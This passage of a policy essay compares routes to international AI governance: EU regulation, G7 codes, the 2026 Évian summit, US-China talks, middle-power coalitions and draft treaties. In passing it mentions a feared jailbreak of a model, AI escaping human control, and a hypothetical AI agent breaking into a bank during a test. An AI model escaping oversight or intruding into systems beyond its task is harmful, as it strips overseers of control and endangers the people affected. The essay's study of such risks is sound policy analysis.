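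4. Having paid to comply, the company would like its rivals at home to pay too, so it has a reason to support a similar law there. Some governments copy the law anyway, because that is easier than drafting one.

By the third step, the rules have spread without any government outside the EU signing anything, and the fourth step can turn them into law elsewhere. Bradford adds that the regulator must be able to enforce its rules and must want them to be strict. It also helps that consumers, unlike investors, can't easily move abroad to escape the rules.

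The third step is the doubtful one for AI. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, so it will probably do any testing or documentation the EU requires for the model as a whole. Other duties, such as having a person check a system's decisions, concern how customers use the system, and a company can meet those in Europe alone. It can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable.

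The EU has also weakened the effect by delaying parts of the Act. Its duties for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, the Korean company has much less reason to redesign its software, and a government considering copying the law can't see how it works in practice. The delay also gives companies reason to think that lobbying may get them more time. Korea's own AI law, which places similar extra duties on "high-impact" systems, took effect in January 2026, before the European duties.

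The Act's main duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's proposal did not postpone them. These duties matter most for frontier AI, and they are the ones companies are most likely to follow worldwide, because they concern the model itself. So the delay mainly affects the rules on particular uses, where the Brussels effect was already weaker.

The European version has one clear advantage over Amodei's: it doesn't depend on the United States agreeing to lead. But it gives outsiders even less of a say. A country could eventually join Amodei's coalition and vote on its standards, if the coalition held votes. Brazil can't join the EU, so its companies would follow rules that Europeans wrote. The UN's supporters object to the whole present system for the same reason.

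### From Hiroshima to Évian

The G7's record supports the claim that like-minded states agree quickly, at least on easy things. Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, launched the Hiroshima Process that May. By the end of October, the leaders had endorsed a code of conduct that recommends eleven actions to developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The UN General Assembly later took eight months just to agree to set up a forum and a panel.

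The comparison makes the G7 look more effective than it is, because the code is voluntary and addressed to companies, so governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The published answers make it easier to compare companies, but the OECD does not audit what they submit. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* notes that the G7's work on AI has so far produced principles and codes but no enforceable regulation.

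The Hiroshima Process offers some evidence that outsiders will join later. In 2024 Japan started a "Friends Group" for governments that support the process. It launched with 49 countries and regions, most of which had no part in drafting the code. But joining commits them to very little, so the group's size is better evidence of the G7's convening power than of outsiders' willingness to accept demanding rules.

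The G7 took up frontier AI more seriously at the Évian summit in France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days before it opened, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders, and The Next Web reported that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

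The leaders discussed AI over a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, noted that the G7 had held a formal session of this kind only once before, with internet companies in 2011. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the lunch to call for a US-led coalition that would shape international standards, according to anonymous sources cited by CNBC. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it. Altman proposed a broader international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give expert, impartial analysis of risks, which would be hard to do without China.

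The European leaders' more immediate aim was to regain access to the American models. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders were discussing a way for selected partners to use them despite the restrictions (carried by Arab News as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Stargardter reported that these "trusted partners" could be countries or companies and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led the talks and had already discussed options with Amodei. Diplomats told The National (2026) that the conversations were "delicate and evolving".

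France had invited five countries from outside the G7 to the summit: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and Korea. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, said the wider gathering brought in "other democracies in partnership". Egypt under President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi is not a democracy by any usual measure, so the test of shared values was already loose. France did not invite China, although G7 members and partners had held a videoconference with it on 11 June about trade imbalances. Macron treated China as a necessary participant on trade but announced a frontier-AI "platform" only for democracies. It would develop common standards and share information on security, and ministers were to finalise it in September.

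The summit settled little. In their statement on growth, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to study the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, and a cyber expert group to share more information. Egypt, Kenya and Korea backed the statement, which was the only summit text that dealt with frontier models. It does not name Brazil or India as supporters, though both were invited to Évian. Their absence may have had nothing to do with AI, since most of the statement is about trade imbalances, energy and industrial subsidies, and either government could have objected to those parts. Still, India and Brazil are the kind of countries a like-minded group would most need to win over.

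On the summit's last day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced that Beijing was speeding up work on its own AI organisation, later founded as WAICO, and invited every country to join. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported that American companies mostly sell subscriptions to their models, while anyone with an internet connection can download Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen. These downloads make the coalition less attractive. A government that doesn't qualify as a trusted partner can't get the best models, but it can get free ones that will be good enough for many purposes.

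### Dangers from outside the group

Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, is the most direct reply to Amodei. Ryan accepts Amodei's account of the risks and his call for governments to block unsafe models, but objects that those risks "do not stop at coalition boundaries". A biological weapon designed with the help of AI, or an AI system that escaped human control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. He concludes that the rules must be global too.

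Harm from frontier AI models may spread everywhere, but only a few companies in a few countries build them. If the United States tests a model and blocks its release, people in Kenya are safer too, even if Kenya hasn't signed anything. A small coalition that included every frontier developer could in principle protect the whole world, so the danger alone doesn't show that every state must be included.

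Amodei's coalition leaves out China's developers. Ryan argues that checking compliance "requires visibility where the risks actually sit", and some of those risks are in Chinese laboratories. Denying those laboratories chips may slow them down, but it doesn't let anyone inspect them and gives Beijing little reason to allow inspections. The coalition also couldn't recall an open-weight model that a Chinese company had already published. Ryan made this objection in June, before the two later essays appeared, and Amodei's support since then for safety talks with China partly meets it. The argument about inspection is strong, but it supports adding only China and perhaps a few others, not the 150 or so countries without large computing hubs.

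Ryan's point about legitimacy does apply to developing countries. They often have hospitals that can't absorb a sudden surge of patients and infrastructure with weak cyber defences, so they are among the most exposed to the dangers that worry Amodei. His essay mentions them once, as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the most exposed states to be central to setting standards for testing and reporting, and thinks democracies undermine their claim to authority when they write rules without letting others contribute. Ryan goes too far in describing the coalition as closed, because Amodei would admit any country prepared to meet its standards. But the founders would already have chosen those standards before other countries could qualify.

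Ryan's alternative also has problems. He proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification and cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, because it was meant for rivals as well as friends. That treaty became nearly universal, but the United States and the Soviet Union first tabled identical drafts, in 1967, and other states negotiated from those. He also acknowledges that inspection has failed before. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which ended years of talks. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to doubt his preferred forum, since those talks were open to every party to the convention and one powerful state could still end them.

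### When the leading member cuts off the others

The June order raised a different worry, about what the United States might do to its own partners. The restriction applied to all foreign nationals, so it treated a German bank or a Canadian hospital the same as a Chinese company. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Newsday reported that Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist".

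The American government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after eighteen days. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), but he did not mention the interests of allies. Sobhan reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

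Defenders of an American-led coalition can reply that this was a brief emergency measure, and that any serious regulator will sometimes have to withdraw a dangerous product. Amodei wants the government to have that power, but only for four specific risks, and with outside testing and protection against arbitrary decisions. His proposal does not distinguish between users by nationality, so an order under it would have treated a German bank and an American one alike.

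Another reply is that Washington has good commercial reasons not to restrict access again. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. That is probably true over several years, but it did not stop the administration in June, when it judged that security mattered more. A partner that bases its cyber defences on an American model therefore has to plan for losing access to it.

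The best reply is that partners need a formal coalition because they have no protection now. A "trusted partner" agreement could promise them continued access, or at least some warning before they lose it. Amodei's essay proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment, but it makes no similar promise about models and leaves each country with "full authority over its own affairs". Under those terms, Washington could repeat the June order without breaking any coalition rule.

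Other G7 members are already preparing for that possibility. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes governments seeking access to American models while spending heavily on their own computing. The two aims can coexist for some time, because a country with its own models can bargain for better terms. But as these countries become more independent, the United States loses some of the control over supply that was supposed to hold an American-led coalition together.

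The European version is less vulnerable because no one can cut the EU off from its own market. It still depends on companies being free to sell there, and the EU cannot set conditions on a model if the US government bars its developer from exporting it.

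## The case for starting with a few key states

A group chosen for shared values leaves out China, and the one forum open to every state has no mandate to negotiate. Supporters of starting with a few key states would instead choose the first members for their ability to make an agreement work.

Proponents of starting with a few key states disagree about which should come first. Some would begin with the United States and China, whose companies build the frontier models. Others would begin with middle powers, meaning other states with significant strength in AI, industry or diplomacy, because waiting for the United States and China could take years.

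### Why Washington and Beijing

Nearly all the companies that build frontier models are subject to US or Chinese law, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the danger from these models. Having the other 191 UN members sign as well would add little at first.

Competition between the United States and China is another reason to start with them. Each government may want its companies to be careful but fear that caution would let the other country take the lead. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found this concern among researchers' main reasons for preferring international agreements to national laws. A pact among democracies or one led by China can't remove this pressure unless both the United States and China join.

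Key states can cooperate without sharing values, as long as they fear some of the same things. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the two countries' renewed talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. By July, the company had let about 150 selected organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore had to worry about a model it couldn't examine, while American officials worried about who else might get hold of something similar.

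Experts who favour these talks disagree about how ambitious they should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doesn't expect arms control but thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism, with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is too ambitious for now. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without making either side's conduct depend on the other's.

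In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite this as a precedent, argue that each government already had its own reasons for the policy, so the two had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Such talks are easier to start, but they make little use of what distinguishes these two countries from others. If each side does only what it would have done anyway, the competitive pressure remains. Relieving it takes a bargain in which one side holds back because the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off such a bargain until the two countries trust each other more. Exchanging testing methods could still be useful, but Britain or Singapore could do that with China too.

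Even a modest exchange can fail if the wrong people attend. When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

### Three summits in 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May recorded an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability, a result she called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

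Officials made the clearest commitments on AI in remarks after the leaders' meeting. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep the models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is a looser commitment than a protocol. A commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

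Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September produced firmer results, because both governments put them in writing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two AI commitments in their statements: a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI due to meet in November. China's statement was a single page with few details.

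*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 25 September named the second of these the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said that China had agreed to use it. Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank during a test, officials in Washington would have no published rule on whether to call.

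The channel goes about as far as MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped in July. They had suggested a commitment to make contact between meetings if something urgent happened. The reported terms include none of the red lines Triolo wanted.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The evidence for what they agreed there is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

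The Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither. The state news agency Xinhua published it, and Xiong (2026) republished it in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents these as his own recommendations, not as points the two sides agreed on. They did agree to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically.

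Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since Chinese summaries of such meetings are brief and Beijing would probably give up little by promising to keep humans involved. But it is hard to hold a government to an understanding that only the other side has described, and Bessent described it in two different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone picking out a single vehicle to attack, but the second might not. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

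The reported results of the three summits include no inspections and no limit on the models either country may train or release. The United States also kept its chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

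MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended that the talks exclude export controls, China's access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models. They argued that Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its companies. Leaving these subjects out has probably made the talks possible. But they are also the subjects on which each side most wants something from the other, so a bargain big enough to slow the competition would almost certainly have to include them. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

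### The other 191 states

Other countries would have to accept any such bargain between the two powers. For instance, the United States might let China buy better chips if China restricted the open-weight models its companies publish. MacCarthy and Schonander mention such a trade only to reject it. Both governments could present it as a gain for safety. But a health ministry in Peru that had built its services on a free Chinese model might stop getting updates, and it would have had no say in the decision.

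Even the incident channel could leave other countries uninformed. A failure that began in an American or Chinese laboratory might do its first damage in India, whose government would get no warning through a bilateral channel.

Defenders of the talks can reply that exchanging technical advice doesn't decide anything for anyone else. MacCarthy and Schonander would also widen the talks over time into a network of specialised officials from many countries, but they insist that this wider forum should not regulate. Their example is the international network of testing institutes, which they regret was founded without China. This reply works only while the talks remain modest, because the more the two powers constrain their companies, the more their decisions will affect people elsewhere.

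A better reply is that the two powers could agree on a first draft and then let others change it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states would still start from a text that suited the two powers, but they could bargain over it, which they could not do with a bilateral deal presented as finished.

### Middle powers going first

So far, the two powers have agreed on too little to settle much for anyone. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that other governments shouldn't wait for the two powers. Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, were both involved in the UN's Advisory Body on AI. They published their commentary on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened in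 Geneva.

Chesterman and Hall welcome the Dialogue because it gives every country a seat, but they want a permanent International Artificial Intelligence Agency to follow it. The agency would maintain shared evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments regulate. It would also give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

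They think a coalition of committed states could start the agency together with scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies. Not every state has to agree first, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but don't think the two should be able to "hold the entire process hostage" at the start.

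Chesterman and Hall name as possible founders Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea in Asia; and the Gulf states. Four of these belong to the G7, but the inclusion of the Gulf monarchies shows that membership would not be limited to democracies. The list omits Brazil and Russia, although the names are only examples.

Chesterman and Hall also argue that the main divide is between governments and companies, not between East and West, because every government is dealing with technology that private firms develop with little public oversight. Swiss and Chinese officials therefore share a problem, but they don't have equal power to solve it. In June, a single order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, whereas the Swiss government could at most have kept them out of Switzerland.

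### What middle powers can use as leverage

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has some control over how companies deploy models and what developers have to demonstrate about them. That control comes from its market, regional influence or regulation. Because it has no frontier developer, it can't regulate a model while a company is creating it.

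Suppose Britain, India, Japan and Korea agreed that their hospitals, banks and ministries would buy only models that had passed the same set of safety tests. A developer might ignore one of these countries, but it would lose far more business by ignoring all four. One shared set of tests would also be cheaper for it than four national ones. EU rules spread in a similar way, except that here each country would have helped to write the tests. Some middle powers also make equipment or components that the chip industry needs.

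They also have expertise. Scholefield and colleagues cite the joint tests that the British and American institutes ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models as proof that public bodies can audit private developers. But the developers took part voluntarily, and a middle power has few ways to make an American company keep taking part.

Rules about sales also don't affect models that aren't for sale. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the model was already capable enough to alarm two governments, but the public couldn't buy it. A company can train a model like that and use it only for its own research, without being subject to any foreign purchasing rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* identifies a partial exception in the EU, whose requirements may eventually oblige developers to change frontier models themselves. Those requirements could influence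 developers only if the EU specifies them early enough.

The obvious objection to a middle-power coalition is that it would bind only its members, who don't build the most dangerous systems. Chesterman and Hall respond partly by arguing that it is almost always cheaper to build safeguards before a disaster than to repair the damage afterwards. If a serious AI accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to accept inspections, they would need tests, trained staff and reporting procedures at once, and a middle-power agency could have these ready.

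The history of nuclear inspection offers some support for creating an agency before there are strict rules for it to enforce. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so an existing agency could take on the treaty's inspections. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from its first year, so the precedent doesn't show that an agency would work without the leading powers.

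### Three designs and their first members

Researchers and campaigners have proposed more formal arrangements, and they differ sharply on which states must join at the start. The most demanding is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

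The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. That is a tenth of the threshold above which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Members would also have to allow international monitoring of any computing cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

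Despite these demands, the draft doesn't say how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it enters into force. Members would have 120 days from that date to gather their chips in monitored sites. A government would be unlikely to accept such limits without knowing whether its rivals had accepted them too, so the United States and China would probably have to ratify together.

The draft's fifteen-member Executive Council reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty's members would elect the other ten, with a fair spread across regions. But the five permanent members would have no veto. The Council could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site with eight votes, even if all five objected. That may be fairer to everyone else, but it gives the United States and China, the two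 states that matter most, a strong reason to refuse to join.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a related proposal from the same institute, acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder "conditional" treaty that would let companies keep building powerful models unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold, and any developer above it would have to pass audits of its models, security and management. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, the government responsible would have to ensure that work on it paused.

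Scholefield and colleagues name only the United States and China as states the treaty would have to include to be effective. They expect that many other states would want to sign if these two leading countries also agreed to trade AI products only with states that met the standards. One problem with the plan is that an international network of safety institutes would oversee the treaty, and China does not belong to the existing network.

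The third design is a series of meetings, with no treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), written before the Paris summit of February 2025, proposes it as a more permanent form for the summits that began at Bletchley. In Track 1, a core group of countries would negotiate on the most advanced AI, with the leading AI companies as observers. In Track 2, many more countries would join to discuss how AI could serve the public.

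Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing Track 1 members by criteria such as their AI capabilities, expert talent, regulations and legal authority over leading developers. They list sixteen possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list leaves out Russia and every African and Latin American country, including Brazil.

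| Design | Required at the start | Brazil | China | India | Republic of Korea | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It | No state named | Could win an elected council seat | Reserved council seat | Could win an elected council seat | Could win an elected council seat | Reserved council seat |
| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | United States and China | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
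| Two-track summits, Velasco and colleagues | Core group, with sixteen suggested members | Not on the list | On the list | On the list | On the list | Not on the list |

China is the only one of the five with a special place in all three. Whether Russia has one depends on how a design defines power. The permanent Security Council seats reflect the outcome of the Second World War, so Russia has one and India doesn't, while a list based mainly on AI includes India instead of Russia.

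The two-track plan would have given Brazil a smaller role than it had at the Bletchley summit, where Britain invited it to the first day, and at Seoul, where it took part again. Under the plan, Track 1 members would choose the hosts and set the agenda for advanced AI, while Brazil would need an invitation to Track 2. The membership criteria are also loose enough to look arbitrary. Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are listed individually, even though the EU is listed too.

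Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a small group may lose legitimacy, that a few powerful members may dominate it, and that agreeing on fair criteria will be difficult. Sumaya Nur Adan, who made the case for including developing countries early, is one of the paper's thirty authors, although the paper notes that not all of them agree with every recommendation. The summits then moved towards broad participation, with more than 90 countries expected in Paris and a similarly broad summit in India a year later.

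The three designs also differ in how much power they give to a state that refuses to join. The conditional treaty needs both the United States and China, so either could stop it by staying out. Chesterman and Hall want to deny them that power. A coalition that needs neither can start whenever its members choose, but the companies building the most capable models would be outside its jurisdiction.

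## Whether a smaller group agrees on more

Supporters of starting small, whether with democracies or with a few key states, usually assume that fewer governments can agree on more. That assumption is their main practical reason for leaving other states out. Political scientists have debated it since the 1990s in terms of breadth, meaning how many states an agreement covers, and depth, meaning how much it makes them change what they do.

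### Five states and one rule

Suppose five governments are negotiating limits on risky AI training, and the most restraint they will each accept is 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 units. The units are hypothetical, but one could stand for a fixed amount of computing power that a government stops its companies from using. If every member must follow the same rule and any member can walk away, the rule can be no stricter than the least willing member will accept.

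| Arrangement | Restraint per state | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, all five states | 1 | 5 |
| One rule, first four states | 3 | 12 |
| One rule, first three states | 6 | 18 |
| One rule, first two states | 8 | 16 |
| Separate duties, all five states | 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 | 28 |

A common rule for all five states yields 5 units, while one for only the first three yields 18. With two states the rule is stricter still, but the total falls because the third state does nothing. So in this example, a small group works better, though not the smallest possible one.

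Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, made the best-known case for starting small. In their model, members vote on a single policy, so the result depends on who has a vote. If eleven states range from most to least cooperative and a simple majority decides, they adopt the policy preferred by the sixth state, in the middle. If only the five most cooperative states are members, they adopt the third state's preferred policy, which is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that large bodies that "start out small will tend to become deeper" than those that begin with many members. Other states can join later, once they are willing to accept the existing standard.

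Downs and his co-authors assumed that decisions take a two-thirds majority, which helps to explain how the founders' standard could survive enlargement. Suppose the five founders have settled on the third state's preferred rule, and the other six then join. Loosening the rule now takes eight votes out of eleven. Exactly eight members want it looser, so all of them must agree, including the fourth state, which wants only a slight change. If the states' preferences are evenly spaced, the rule loosens somewhat but stays stricter than the one the sixth state prefers.

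### Letting duties differ

The analysis so far assumes that all members accept the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off exists only because of this assumption. If each of the five states can take on its own duty, admitting the two least willing does not reduce what the other three provide, and the total rises to 28 units. Those three provide 24 units, compared with 18 when they form an exclusive group under a single rule, because the two most willing no longer have to limit themselves to what the third will accept.

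Many treaties set different terms for different members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set different emission levels for different members. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals left the United States, Japan and Canada each with a different level of pollution. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals. Gilligan adds that when 23 countries founded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, nobody excluded a state for being too protectionist. India was an early member, though it was one of the most protectionist states in the world.

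In his own model, including a laggard can even lead the other members to do more. One state proposes an agreement, choosing which states to invite and how much each may pollute. If any invited state refuses, the proposal fails and bargaining starts again, perhaps with a different proposer. Once all of them accept, members punish any state that cheats by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

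Gilligan gives an example in which four states would each emit 1 unit without an agreement and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. An agreement among all five reduces the total to 2.182, while one that excludes the fifth state reduces it only to 3.465. Part of the difference comes from the fifth state, which keeps emitting 2 units when excluded instead of cutting to 1.34. But the other four also emit more without it, about 1.47 units between them instead of 0.84. When the fifth state cuts its emissions, all the others benefit, so the proposer can ask them for bigger cuts in return. The proposer itself cuts slightly less than it would in the smaller group, but the difference is far too small to cancel the gain.

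This strong result rests on assumptions that fit AI poorly. In the model, a state that refuses to join only delays the agreement, so it can't stay out and benefit from the others' restraint, as the fifth state would prefer to do. Real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges.

The states in his model also care about the harm they suffer, not their position relative to rivals. In the five-state agreement, three members cut to 11 per cent of their original level, while the laggard keeps about two-thirds. American officials who think the country's lead over China is its best protection would be very unlikely to sign an AI agreement with those proportions, even if it made everyone safer.

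Separate duties also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier describe a trade-off in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. Offering every state the same agreement gives some states more incentive than they need to comply. Tailoring the terms to each state avoids that but requires much more bargaining. This is manageable with five states, but with 193 it might take up most of the time that supporters of small groups hope to save.

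Some agreements do need an identical rule for every member. Gilligan gives the example of Europe's single currency, where governments argued openly about letting a "hard core" go ahead and set conditions that kept some countries out. The closest match in AI is a ban on training above a set amount of computing power, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. If a single model trained above that limit could kill everybody, a more lenient limit for one member defeats the ban. Duties can differ much more easily for testing recruitment software, reporting incidents or paying for poorer countries' training. Gilligan's argument is therefore weakest for the dangers that most worry supporters of a frontier agreement.

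### When restraint moves abroad

The 18 units from the group of three are worth less if the restricted activity moves to countries outside it, which is called leakage. If half of the activity the group gives up moves elsewhere, the 18 units become 9, still more than the 5 from a common rule for all states. At 80 per cent leakage, the group achieves 3.6. The two approaches are equal when 18 × (1 − leakage) = 5, so the small group does worse than the common rule once leakage passes 13/18, or about 72 per cent.

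That calculation assumes that only the five states matter, so no activity can move outside the group once all five join. It also assumes that a unit of restraint has the same value in every country, that members keep their promises, and that states outside the group do nothing on their own. If members have separate duties, activity could still move from a strict member to a lenient one, unless each government's duty caps its country's total activity.

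The most doubtful assumption in the simple version of the trade-off is that a government's willingness doesn't depend on who else joins. Suppose the fourth state is the first state's main rival. The first might accept 10 units if its rival joins but only 4 if it doesn't. The common rule for the group of three would then be 4, for a total of 12, the same as four states with a rule of 3. Any leakage to the fourth state would make the larger group better. This is the logic behind insisting on both the United States and China.

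Gilligan's model also leaves out leakage. In it, excluded states don't change how much they pollute in response to what members do, though he notes that under a different assumption about what states want, they could pollute more as others cut back. Adding this would usually strengthen his case for including them, since an excluded state would then do more harm.

### When it pays to keep states out

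A government cannot use either model to work out which kind of problem it faces. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) offer some guidance through conjectures, which they asked other scholars to test on real cases. They expect states to restrict membership when members have strong incentives to cheat, or when governments are unsure what other governments want. They expect more open membership when the main dispute is over who gets what.

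Cheating is harder to control in a large group, partly because punishment also hurts states that comply. If three states have an agreement and one keeps breaking it, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. Restricting membership helps most when a group can reserve the benefits for its members, as a military alliance can. Koremenos and colleagues contrast this with cutting CFC emissions, where a state that refuses to cut its own still benefits from the repaired ozone layer. AI has benefits of both kinds. A coalition can keep its chips and best models to itself, but preventing an AI-designed epidemic protects non-members too.

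Governments that doubt each other's intentions can learn something from a demanding entry requirement. A state that rewrites its trade laws to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) has taken a step that an insincere applicant would probably avoid. Joining most AI bodies, like the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process, requires very little, so membership is almost no guide to how a government would behave under a binding rule.

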